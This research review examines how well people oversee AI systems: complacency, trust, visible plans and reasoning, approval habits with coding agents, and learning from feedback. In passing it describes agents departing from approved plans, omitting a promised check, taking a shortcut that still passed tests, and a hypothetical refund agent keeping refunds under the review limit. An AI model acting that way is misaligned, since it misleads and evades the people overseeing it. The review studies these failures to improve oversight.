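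All the experiments used imaginary jobs. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-generated posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the other said shipping was free on all orders, when it was free only on orders over $50. The researchers told some participants that they had to verify the content thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. The others were responsible only for basic verification, and their posts could go to the client without a manager's review.

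People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the false posts. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the post about opening hours by about 75% and the post about shipping by about 60%. Complacency made no clear difference to whether people accepted the two correct posts, which suggests that accountable participants weren't just rejecting everything to be safe.

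The second experiment is the closest to frontline work. In it, 160 retail workers, 42 of whom had worked in retail for more than ten years, checked an AI-generated summary of customer reviews. The summary said that customers liked the colour options, but none of the reviews had mentioned colours. The pattern was the same as before, and workers with more experience were no less complacent. However, the report and the brand were made up, and no real manager was waiting for the report.

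Le and Kunz also found that the effect of accountability depended on working conditions. In a fourth experiment, the AI left out a customer's complaint about a missing charger when it prepared a refund request. The researchers varied how complicated the refund procedure was and whether they asked participants to imagine having several other urgent jobs. Participants who felt unaccountable were clearly more complacent only when the procedure was complicated and the workload was heavy. Perhaps people with an easy task and plenty of time have little reason to skip a check, whether or not they feel accountable. In later experiments, complacency reduced people's willingness to check more when they shared the work with a team. It increased their acceptance of errors less when the company judged them by results rather than by whether they had followed the right procedure.

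These experiments are weaker evidence for the effect of working conditions than they first appear, partly because the instructions changed more than just accountability. The less accountable participants were also told that their job was only basic verification, so those who checked less were partly doing what the manager asked.

A bigger problem is that the main analyses compare participants by how accountable they said they felt, not by the groups the researchers assigned them to. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the feeling, and a conscientious person may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The analyses also linked accountability to accepted errors indirectly, through participants' own reports of their complacency. In the first three experiments, felt accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false output.

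Le and Kunz tried to rule out belief as an explanation. In their third experiment, which used a car dealer's promotional email, they measured whether people deferred to the AI as an expert. Feeling less accountable didn't increase this deference, so lower accountability doesn't seem to lead to errors by making the AI look more expert. But belief could still have an effect of its own. The estimated effect of deference on accepting the false email (0.26) was a little smaller than that of complacency (0.34), though it wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers directly compared the two routes from accountability to error, they found no significant difference between them.

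The retail experiment gives another hint that attitudes matter. Each extra point in how ready workers felt to use AI roughly doubled their odds of accepting the false summary, about the same effect as an extra point of complacency. Although readiness to use AI isn't a belief about foresight, it is an attitude rather than a working condition.

What people are accountable for also matters. Le and Kunz's participants had to justify their checking. The Allegheny screeners and, by TDU's account, the UPS drivers had to answer for their overrides, which pressured them to go along with the system. Under the threshold rule, a penalty for overriding gives workers less reason to check, because they could be penalized for acting on what they find. A company that responds to AI complacency by monitoring its workers more closely could get more checking or less, depending on which mistakes it punishes.

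### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave everyone the same conditions and recorded who checked a chatbot's answers. The 199 participants, recruited online, answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. A button next to the answer opened a web search, and participants could use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' own accounts of how much they had checked.

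Participants fell largely into two camps. On all six questions, 82 of them visited an ordinary website, meaning one that wasn't another chatbot or an AI summary, while 63 never visited one at all. The particular question made almost no difference, and neither did whether the chatbot's answer was right. (Few people did nothing whatsoever, since many of those who avoided ordinary websites asked the chatbot a follow-up question or consulted another AI.)

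Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who visited ordinary websites. People with more trust were much less likely to visit those sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, and raised the odds of agreeing when it was right by about 70%.

This is the strongest evidence here that what people bring to a task affects their oversight. Everyone had the same search button, the same kind of question and the same small payment, but some people checked everything and others almost nothing. The experiment didn't vary working conditions, so it can't show that they are unimportant. A tight deadline, for example, might have stopped even the people who checked most.

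It is also unclear whether the trust or the checking came first. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the questions, when people who checked had already had three chances to find the chatbot making a mistake. Experience with a task can change beliefs quite quickly. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, people who had seen the tool or companion video rated language models lower on abilities such as reasoning if they had already worked through Theta's eight responses. However, the 82 people who visited a website for every question must have done so on the first one, before the chatbot had given them any reason to distrust it, so their habit of checking predated the experiment.

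Agreement was linked even more strongly to how hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot than to their general trust in it. Participants rated this difficulty after each question. When they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were far less likely to agree with its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The same timing problem applies, since someone who had just found that the chatbot was wrong would naturally say the question had been hard for it.

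Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up the same wrong answer the chatbot gave. People who said they knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they weren't significantly more likely to look elsewhere. They may have been better at judging what they found. Researchers who measure only how often people check would miss this, as would managers who count clicks on a "verify" button.

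The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. As with Iris, warmth affected how people felt about the system but had no clear effect on how often they looked at other sources. Unlike the driving study, this one also found that warmth increased errors, roughly doubling the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Neither a belief about how chatbots work nor a working condition explains that effect very well.

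### What happens when both change

None of these experiments varied both beliefs and working conditions. Rismani and colleagues changed what people knew about the tool but gave everyone the same time limit and the same freedom to reject a suggestion. The two groups also felt about equally accountable for their letters, with average ratings of 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5. Chen and colleagues changed the message about the technology but not the task. Yazan and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner and accuracy but not the beliefs participants arrived with.

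Le and Kunz's refund experiment comes closest to answering this question, because it varied accountability, complexity and workload, and also measured whether people deferred to the AI as an expert. In the basic analysis, that deference predicted complacency more strongly than felt accountability did, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.16. Both coefficients come from comparing people's own reports, so they don't show that deference or felt accountability caused the complacency. But they fit poorly with the claim that lack of accountability is the primary driver. They suggest instead that people are most complacent when they think highly of the AI and also feel that nobody will hold them to account.

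Judging from workplace examples, the case for working conditions still looks stronger in frontline work. The Allegheny screeners and UPS drivers felt pressure to act against their own beliefs. Their beliefs about the system were not the obstacle, and a better explanation of it would have changed nothing. These examples mostly involve authority and fear of trouble, which the four experimental studies did not vary, except through the accountability instructions in Le and Kunz's scenarios. The examples also provide little evidence about how often a belief changes what workers do when they are free to act on it.

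The evidence that beliefs affect checking comes mainly from comparing different people. Those who trusted chatbots checked much less than those who didn't, but a short video meant to change people's beliefs barely changed overall reliance. A video may be too weak to change a habit that took years to form. Trust and checking may also both reflect something else, such as a generally cautious temperament, in which case changing the belief wouldn't change the behavior.

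Belief in AI foresight could still affect checking even if general beliefs about AI turn out to have small effects, because a worker who thinks the AI plans ahead may assume an odd step has a purpose. The tasks in these experiments had no steps of that kind. Nothing later in a task could justify a spelling mistake or the wrong opening hours for a shop, so participants had no reason to excuse an error as part of a plan, whatever they believed about the AI. A delivery driver who is sent west first does have that reason, but also has a van full of parcels and a manager who counts deviations, which could discourage the driver from questioning the route whatever the driver believes.

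## Does seeing an AI's plan help people catch its mistakes?

Unlike the systems in the experiments on beliefs and working conditions, many AI agents for writing software now list their planned steps before starting work. The agent analyzes the task, writes the list, and waits for the user to approve or change it.

The three views predict different effects. Operations researchers would expect a visible plan to prevent mistaken overrides, because workers who can see the later steps can tell what an odd early step is for. UPS's demonstration rides for ORION worked on the same principle. Ethnographers would expect workers to compare the plan with what they know about the job and catch steps that won't work. Human-factors researchers have reason to worry, because a tidy list of steps also gives people the impression that the system has already thought the task through. People may then skim the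 list and, because they have approved it, watch the work less closely afterwards.

### Bad steps and bad plans

A plan can contain a step that is plainly wrong, or it can consist of sensible steps that fail as a whole. Suppose the driver in the earlier example, with one parcel for a house and another for a business further along the road, sees this plan:

1. Deliver to the house.
2. Deliver to the business.
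3. Return to the depot.

Every step looks fine, but this order of stops gets the parcel to the business three minutes late. If the list also included a delivery on a street that closed last week, the driver could spot that mistake by reading one line. But to find the late delivery, the driver has to add up the travel and delivery times, which means doing some of the planning again.

A driver's belief in the program's foresight probably matters more for catching the late delivery than for catching the closed street. A driver who thinks the program has already worked out the times has little reason to work them out again, but a closed street is a problem however far ahead the program looked. How the plan is displayed also matters. If the second line read "Deliver to the business at minute 11 (due by minute 8)", anyone could see that the delivery would be late.

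### Six errands for an AI assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people oversee an agent that plans before it acts. The study gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm and paying off a credit card. The agent used GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than those of late 2026, and acted only in a simulation.

The researchers varied how much control people had over the agent's planning and execution. About half had to accept the agent's plan as it was, while the others could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. When the agent carried out the plan, about half saw only the result, while the others reviewed each action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Combining these conditions gave four groups of about 60 people.

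Three of the six tasks had seemed riskier to people in a pilot, and each of the agent's plans for those three had a fault. These results are for the 63 people who had no control at either stage.

| Task | Fault in the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | No step for looking up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
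| TV repair booking | A surplus step at the end | 90% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | None | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. This fits the worry that people trust any plausible plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

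But the faults were hard to see. The currency plan listed both exchanges correctly and failed only because this agent carried out one action for each main step. A tutorial had explained that rule, but someone who knew only about currency would have found nothing wrong. The extra step in the repair plan, sending the customer the booking number, sounds helpful, but in the researchers' example the agent submitted the repair request twice. The credit card plan is the clearest case of sensible steps that make an incomplete plan, because it lacked a step. None of the three plans could show whether people notice a step that is obviously wrong.

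A plan's quality also didn't predict the result well. The agent usually paid the credit card correctly even though its plan was missing a step. The study counted trust in that plan as misplaced, but people who trusted it were mostly right about what would happen. The study counted trust in the Japan plan as well placed, but the agent nearly always got the trip wrong, mainly by choosing an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

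Letting people edit the plans raised correct results for the currency exchanges only from zero to between 10% and 13%, although splitting the faulty step in two would have fixed the plan. Editing also lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not review the actions. People mistakenly overrode these sound plans even though they could see them in full, which suggests that showing people a good plan is not enough to stop them from making it worse. But being given an editing tool may have led people to think the plan needed changes.

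Reviewing the actions was more useful when the mistake appeared during the work. For the Japan trip, it raised the share of correct results from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, though, people with control at both stages got correct results 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people with no control, and found the work more demanding. Neither kind of control made people better at telling good plans from bad.

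Everyone in the experiment saw a plan, so the results can't show what would have happened without one. The researchers also asked whether people trusted the plan, not whether they thought the agent had looked ahead.

### Moving balls between rooms

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had thirty people recruited online judge plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers has to move balls to the right rooms. Some plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches for the shortest correct sequence of moves, and these were always right. The rest came from a language model, GPT-4o, and were right half the time.

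Participants judged two plans from each source, so guessing would get one right per source on average. They averaged 1.76 correct judgments for the classical planner and 1.52 for the language model, a difference that could be due to chance. They trusted the classical planner far more, rating it 5.7 out of 7 before learning whether its plan was correct, compared with 4.0 for the language model. So they had some ability to tell sound plans from faulty ones. Because the classical planner never made a mistake, people's only errors with it were rejecting good plans, which they did about 12% of the time.

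When the language model's plans came with explanations, the average rose from 1.52 to 1.76, a statistically significant increase. But the researchers wrote the explanations and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. People read this verdict before deciding whether to accept the plan, whereas with the plain language model they decided first. The comparison mostly shows that people do better when told the answer. They still got about 12% of these plans wrong, so some may not have read very carefully.

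In another version, people could ask for a revision by choosing one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line on. Their average fell to 1.38, while their trust at the end was 4.5, compared with 3.9 for the plain language model. Chen and colleagues suggest that people expected the model to correct itself, so they judged the new plan less critically. If so, being able to ask for a revision made people worse at overseeing the plan. But the study was small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

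Some of the faulty plans contained an impossible step, such as leaving room 1 when the robot was in room 3. In others, every step was possible but the plan left a ball in the wrong room. The study reported one combined score for both kinds, so readers can't tell which people missed more often.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many chatbots display reasoning, text that supposedly shows how they reached an answer. This raises the same problem as showing a plan for future actions, because a reader can check each step but can also be impressed just by seeing steps.

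In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants couldn't have solved the problems themselves. The researchers split them into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
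|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they made fewer mistakes overall. But the reasoning didn't help them reject wrong answers, which is the part of oversight that matters for safety. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

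People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. A typical plan is closer to the one-sided argument, since it describes how the task will succeed and leaves out what could go wrong. But each figure in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54% and 47% could easily be chance. The study also didn't distinguish between wrong answers caused by a bad step and those caused by a bad approach.

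*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that explanations written by a language model made people trust and rely on the AI more, which was associated with worse detection of its errors. A tool that helped people find information without recommending a decision reduced their reliance, but tended to make them rely on the AI too little.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on different kinds of error. The researchers asked 800 online workers to each read one piece of an AI's reasoning about a moral situation, such as whether someone's behavior in a picture was acceptable, and say whether the reasoning contained an error. They had added a contradiction to some pieces, added an invented detail to others, and removed an important step from others.

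People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the reasoning that had no planted error, so they probably caught some of the omissions by luck. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

An omission, like the missing step in the credit card plan, can leave every remaining sentence true, so a reader has to work out what should have been there to find the fault. People may catch fewer errors on the job than these figures suggest, because Park and colleagues asked people outright whether there was an error, and few workers get that prompt. But a nurse or dispatcher knows the job well and might notice a missing step that an online worker would overlook.

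Even a careful reader will miss some faults that appear only when someone carries out the plan. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful of two AI-written plans for answering a question. In one case, the preferred plan included a search for the director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit", while the other included a search for his "major films". Both steps sound reasonable, but five people who searched for the box office hit landed on an irrelevant page. Everyone with the less popular plan got the right answer, compared with two-thirds of those with the preferred one.

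### How often users turn down a plan

Most field data on how people treat an AI's plans when the work is their own come from software developers. Like frontline workers, developers oversee agents that other people built. But developers can read the code an agent writes, so they are better able to check it than a driver is to check a route.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. That seems to support the idea that a plan gives people something to check. However, a plan also bundles many actions together. Suppose a user would object to any given action 3% of the time, and the objections are independent. The chance of objecting to at least one action in a plan with 16 of them is

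1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

So users could reject 39% of such plans without thinking any harder about each action than they do about a permission request. The figures also don't show how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved.

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were judging a single visible command rather than a plan, so they could have approved it out of habit, without any belief about the agent's foresight. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it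 had an interest in showing that people approve too readily.

In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six of ten software practitioners interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Their reasons were often sensible, such as being able to undo the changes or intending to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code, having already seen the plan. Human-factors researchers would worry about this second habit, because approving a plan had replaced a check on what the agent did.

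Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans. Like any overall acceptance rate, that figure doesn't show how carefully people checked.

Developers seem to catch many problems after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for corrections once the agent had finished its turn. This works for code because developers can often change it back, but drivers can't undo a trip they have already made.

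People also tend to move from approving each action to looser supervision. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that the company's developers began by approving every file edit and command, then let the agent run on its own as they grew more confident. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. People who loosen approval may still be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more often when something seemed unusual.

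### More checks and more confidence

Felder and colleagues then tested whether a better display would make people check more. Their tool, Waypoint, produces plans that list the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, the alternatives it rejected, and the tests that would show whether each part worked. Users can comment on any line or reject an assumption. Sixteen people with professional software experience each planned two new features for a bookmarking app, one with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary coding agent's planning mode.

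With Waypoint, they made 83 separate comments, questions and requests, compared with 54 in the ordinary mode. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times rather than six, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times rather than seven. They spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising the plan, compared with eight in the ordinary mode.

They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. So the display led people to check more and made them more willing to hand over the work, which fits both the hopeful and the worried views.

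Greater confidence may have been justified, since people had examined the plans more thoroughly. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers planted no errors. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features, as did 16 versions that agents produced without a plan. These tests therefore couldn't show whether the better display helps people catch bad steps or plans that fail as a whole.

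### When the agent leaves the plan

Approving a sound plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that participants had gotten into the plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. One participant had asked the agent to check the finished work against every requirement. The agent put this check in its plan but never did it. Another agent stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile versions of the app, but its work still passed all the feature tests.

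A study by He and colleagues found the same problem with everyday tasks. Of 717 cases with a top-quality plan, 235 ended with the wrong result, mostly because the agent got a detail wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Even someone who judged plans perfectly would have missed these errors unless they also watched what the agent did.

A plan can help users catch an agent's mistakes because it gives them something to compare the agent's actions with. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Among those who had stepped in because an agent went beyond their request, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan.

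*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how hard that comparison can be in practice. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab testing coding agents on tasks from its own research. The lab's researchers had designed the tasks, knew what good work looked like and could study the records afterwards, while a dispatcher has few of these advantages.

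The report divides oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. To steer the agent, the lab had to decide how much of the method to put in the instructions. With few instructions, the agent had to work out the method itself and did slightly worse in one small trial. With detailed instructions, the lab worried that it was doing the important thinking for the agent, and a worker who has to write out every step to get a reliable plan is likewise still doing much of the job.

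A team auditing the agent's work found a mistake that a check of its final numbers would have missed. The agent's task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. Its numbers still fell within the allowed margin because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The same shortcut with a less typical fly would have given the wrong answer.

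Such reviews can take a lot of reading. In one example from Passi and Singh, five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh note that many agents now display their plans and update them as they work, but argue that users also need to know which details would reveal a failure.

The lab's lead researcher had a much quicker way to monitor the agent. One task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he checked on a plot of their positions whether the two lines rose and fell in turn. He didn't need to read the agent's plan for this. Like the call screeners who compared a risk score with the family's file, he used his knowledge of the job to test the output.

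The plot would not reveal every mistake. Some programming languages count list items from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label ends up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs, the lines still alternate, and a biologist might approve every step in the plan.

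## Does experience correct wrong beliefs about foresight?

If a few weeks of use correct a wrong belief about foresight, the resulting mistakes come mostly from newcomers, whom a company can supervise closely until they learn. Otherwise, workers can keep making the same mistakes for years, and newcomers may ask them for advice.

Workers learn a lot from using AI systems. The Allegheny call screeners worked out much of what raised a risk score, and the airport cleaners knew where the robots worked poorly. A screener could rerun the score and see it change within minutes, and a cleaner could watch a robot get stuck. Look-ahead planning is harder to learn about because the benefit of a good step may appear hours later, and only if the worker lets the plan run.

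### What an override hides

In the van example, a driver who stops at the house reaches the business late but gets back to the depot no later, and may decide that the deadline was impossible anyway.

The invented numbers from the earlier Bayes calculation illustrate how much evidence a driver can lose by overriding the program. Out of 1,000 steps, a system that looks ahead produces 360 that look odd but are right, eight times as many as the 45 from a short-sighted system. Finding such a step is therefore strong evidence of foresight. Odd steps that turn out to be wrong don't help tell the systems apart, since both produce 80 of them. A driver who starts out 10% sure that the program looks ahead should be 47% sure after finding one odd step that was right, and 88% sure after two.

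A driver who replaces every odd step never finds out which ones were right. The driver still sees how many steps look odd, which is 440 in 1,000 if the program looks ahead. But someone convinced that the program is short-sighted can explain that number by supposing that it makes far more mistakes:

0.80 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.44

This theory implies that the program is wrong 52% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. The program's planning makes it look incompetent, and nothing the driver sees contradicts that impression.

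The opposite mistake, wrongly crediting a short-sighted program with foresight, is a little easier to discover because the driver follows the program's instructions and experiences the results. But a bad stop may add only ten minutes to a long day, which is easy to miss.

### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

Even when people see every outcome, what they learn depends partly on what they think produced it. For *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided after each one whether to count on the ninth being a success.

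The researchers told one group that the records came from AI models predicting whether a share price would rise or fall. They told a second group that people had made the predictions, and a third that the records showed dice rolls, where any roll above a hidden threshold counted as a success.

To measure reactions to success rates, they compared each record with a copy that had successes and failures swapped. To measure reactions to streaks, they compared each record that had at least four identical outcomes in a row with the same record in reverse order. The table shows how much more often people counted on a success, in percentage points.

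| Supposed source | Mostly successes, compared with mostly failures | More successes late, compared with early |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +61 | About 0 |
| AI | +56 | About 0 |
| Dice | +30 | −14 |

People who thought they were looking at dice expected failures to follow a run of successes, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. They reacted much less to the overall success rate than the other two groups did. The difference between AI and human records is less certain. It was not significant in a simple comparison of the 61 and 56 points, but it was in a statistical model that used every individual decision.

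Herold and colleagues describe people's view of AI as "quasi-human", meaning that participants treated the AI's record as a sign of skill, much as they would a person's, but drew slightly weaker conclusions from it. The label is an interpretation of these reactions, which don't show whether anyone thought the AI had intentions. The AI only made forecasts, so "quasi-human" also doesn't mean that people believed it planned ahead.

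The reactions weren't obviously sensible either. The dice threshold stayed fixed within each record, so six successes out of eight were good evidence that the next roll would succeed, and their order didn't matter. Predicting a share's movement over one day is close to guesswork, so the same six successes were weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill. People may have learned least from the most informative records, though the researchers deliberately didn't assess whether participants' conclusions were correct.

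Participants then learned how many of their 24 decisions had been right. The researchers had selected real ninth outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. For one last round, everyone could choose a record from an AI or a person. Among participants who had been judging the AI, 65% stayed with it after favorable outcomes and 47% after unfavorable ones. Among those who had been judging people, 25% and 12% stayed with people. The effect of feedback didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The score mainly reflected how well participants had guessed, so it gave them little reason to change source.

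People's beliefs about what they are facing can also determine whether they learn to deal with a system that anticipates them. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), 26 people, mostly in their early twenties, played a guessing game against several algorithms. The more sophisticated ones predicted where the player would look next and hid in the other place. The instructions described the game as hide and seek against other players in half the sessions and as a choice between two slot machines in the rest. The choices and feedback were the same, but people beat the sophisticated algorithms when they thought they were facing other players and lost when they thought they were facing slot machines.

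This suggests that a shop supervisor who thinks of a refund agent as a machine with a fixed error rate could watch it for a year without noticing that it keeps refunds below the review limit. But the sample was small, and the algorithms were opponents in a game, while a refund agent may not be an opponent. Qu, Doshi and Goodie note in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* that earlier research generally found that people reason only one level deep about what others think, while newer evidence suggests they reason more deeply in simple, competitive games. Reviewing refunds seldom resembles such a game.

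### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment that gave people much better feedback than a delivery driver gets. With the same AI assistant available throughout, 240 American adults completed ten rounds of each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

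In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. So participants who answered themselves still learned at once whether the AI was right, unlike a driver who overrides a route.

The researchers compared the changes in these estimates with Bayes' rule, which in this setting gives

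change in estimate = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (n + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t counts the answers seen so far, including the latest. The number n measures how firmly someone holds their starting belief, which carries as much weight as n answers already seen. To estimate n, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

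Suppose someone starts at 60% with n = 9. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate should fall by 0.6 ÷ 10, or six points, to 54%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, which would put this person at 57%. After ten answers with three right, as in the grammar task, the rule gives 44%. Someone who moved half as far would still be at 52%, well above the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

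Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Each extra ten points in someone's rating of the AI at the end of one task went with three extra points at the start of the next, or about four in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That judgment seems too strict, since participants were dealing with the same assistant and knew little else about it. But the inference can mislead. For example, a dispatcher whose assistant writes excellent emails may at first expect too much of its schedules.

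These beliefs predicted whether people delegated to the AI. When someone's estimate rose by ten points, the odds that they let the AI answer the next question rose by 17% to 20%, so a person who would otherwise delegate half the time would do so about 54% of the time. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for pictures, where people already delegated often. Among people with the same level of belief in the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

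This is fairly direct evidence that a belief about an AI can accompany a change in reliance, even though the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. However, the belief was about accuracy rather than foresight. The AI planned day trips in the travel task, but participants immediately saw whether each one was right, so nobody had to wait to see whether an odd first step would work. If people update at half speed with complete and instant feedback, a driver with late and partial feedback will probably learn even more slowly.

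### How many errors, and which ones

To learn whether a system looks ahead, people have to notice which steps it gets wrong as well as how many. A short-sighted routing program, for instance, should do badly when the best first stop depends on a later deadline. A driver who keeps only a rough tally of good and bad days will learn how reliable the program is, but not whether it looks ahead.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to the number and pattern of errors. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. Each person saw the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

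Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The software picked a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gave people a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, with average bids of 23 cents after failures on easy ones and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more, because such failures are more surprising.

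Even the response to the number of errors was weak. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as before should have been willing to pay up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bids differed by six cents rather than 20. This may be partly because participants now had to write the tool's instructions, so they also had to allow for their own mistakes.

People may have formed different beliefs about the tool depending on whether it failed on easy or hard diagrams, even though their average bids to use it were about the same. A participant who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could have bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving the average almost unchanged. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's general expectations of AI's usefulness more than errors on hard ones did.

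### A year with a planning system

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, found signs that experience with an AI can weaken the skill a worker needs to judge it. They spent a year studying how cancer specialists at a five-site North American hospital system used a program the paper calls RadPlan. The program proposes radiation doses meant to destroy a tumor while sparing healthy organs, and clinicians review and adjust the proposal.

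The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists, who design the detailed treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians talked through their work as they did it.

The program succeeded by the hospital's usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But some specialists felt their judgment was getting duller, and one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who would normally have made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch in a workshop, they finished but took longer than they used to.

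This is good evidence of what the specialists noticed and worried about, but weak evidence of how much skill they lost. The workshop exercise was informal, and the study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the program. Ehsan and colleagues also found no errors caused by the reduced effort, and plan quality stayed within acceptable limits, so stopping at two plans may simply have been efficient.

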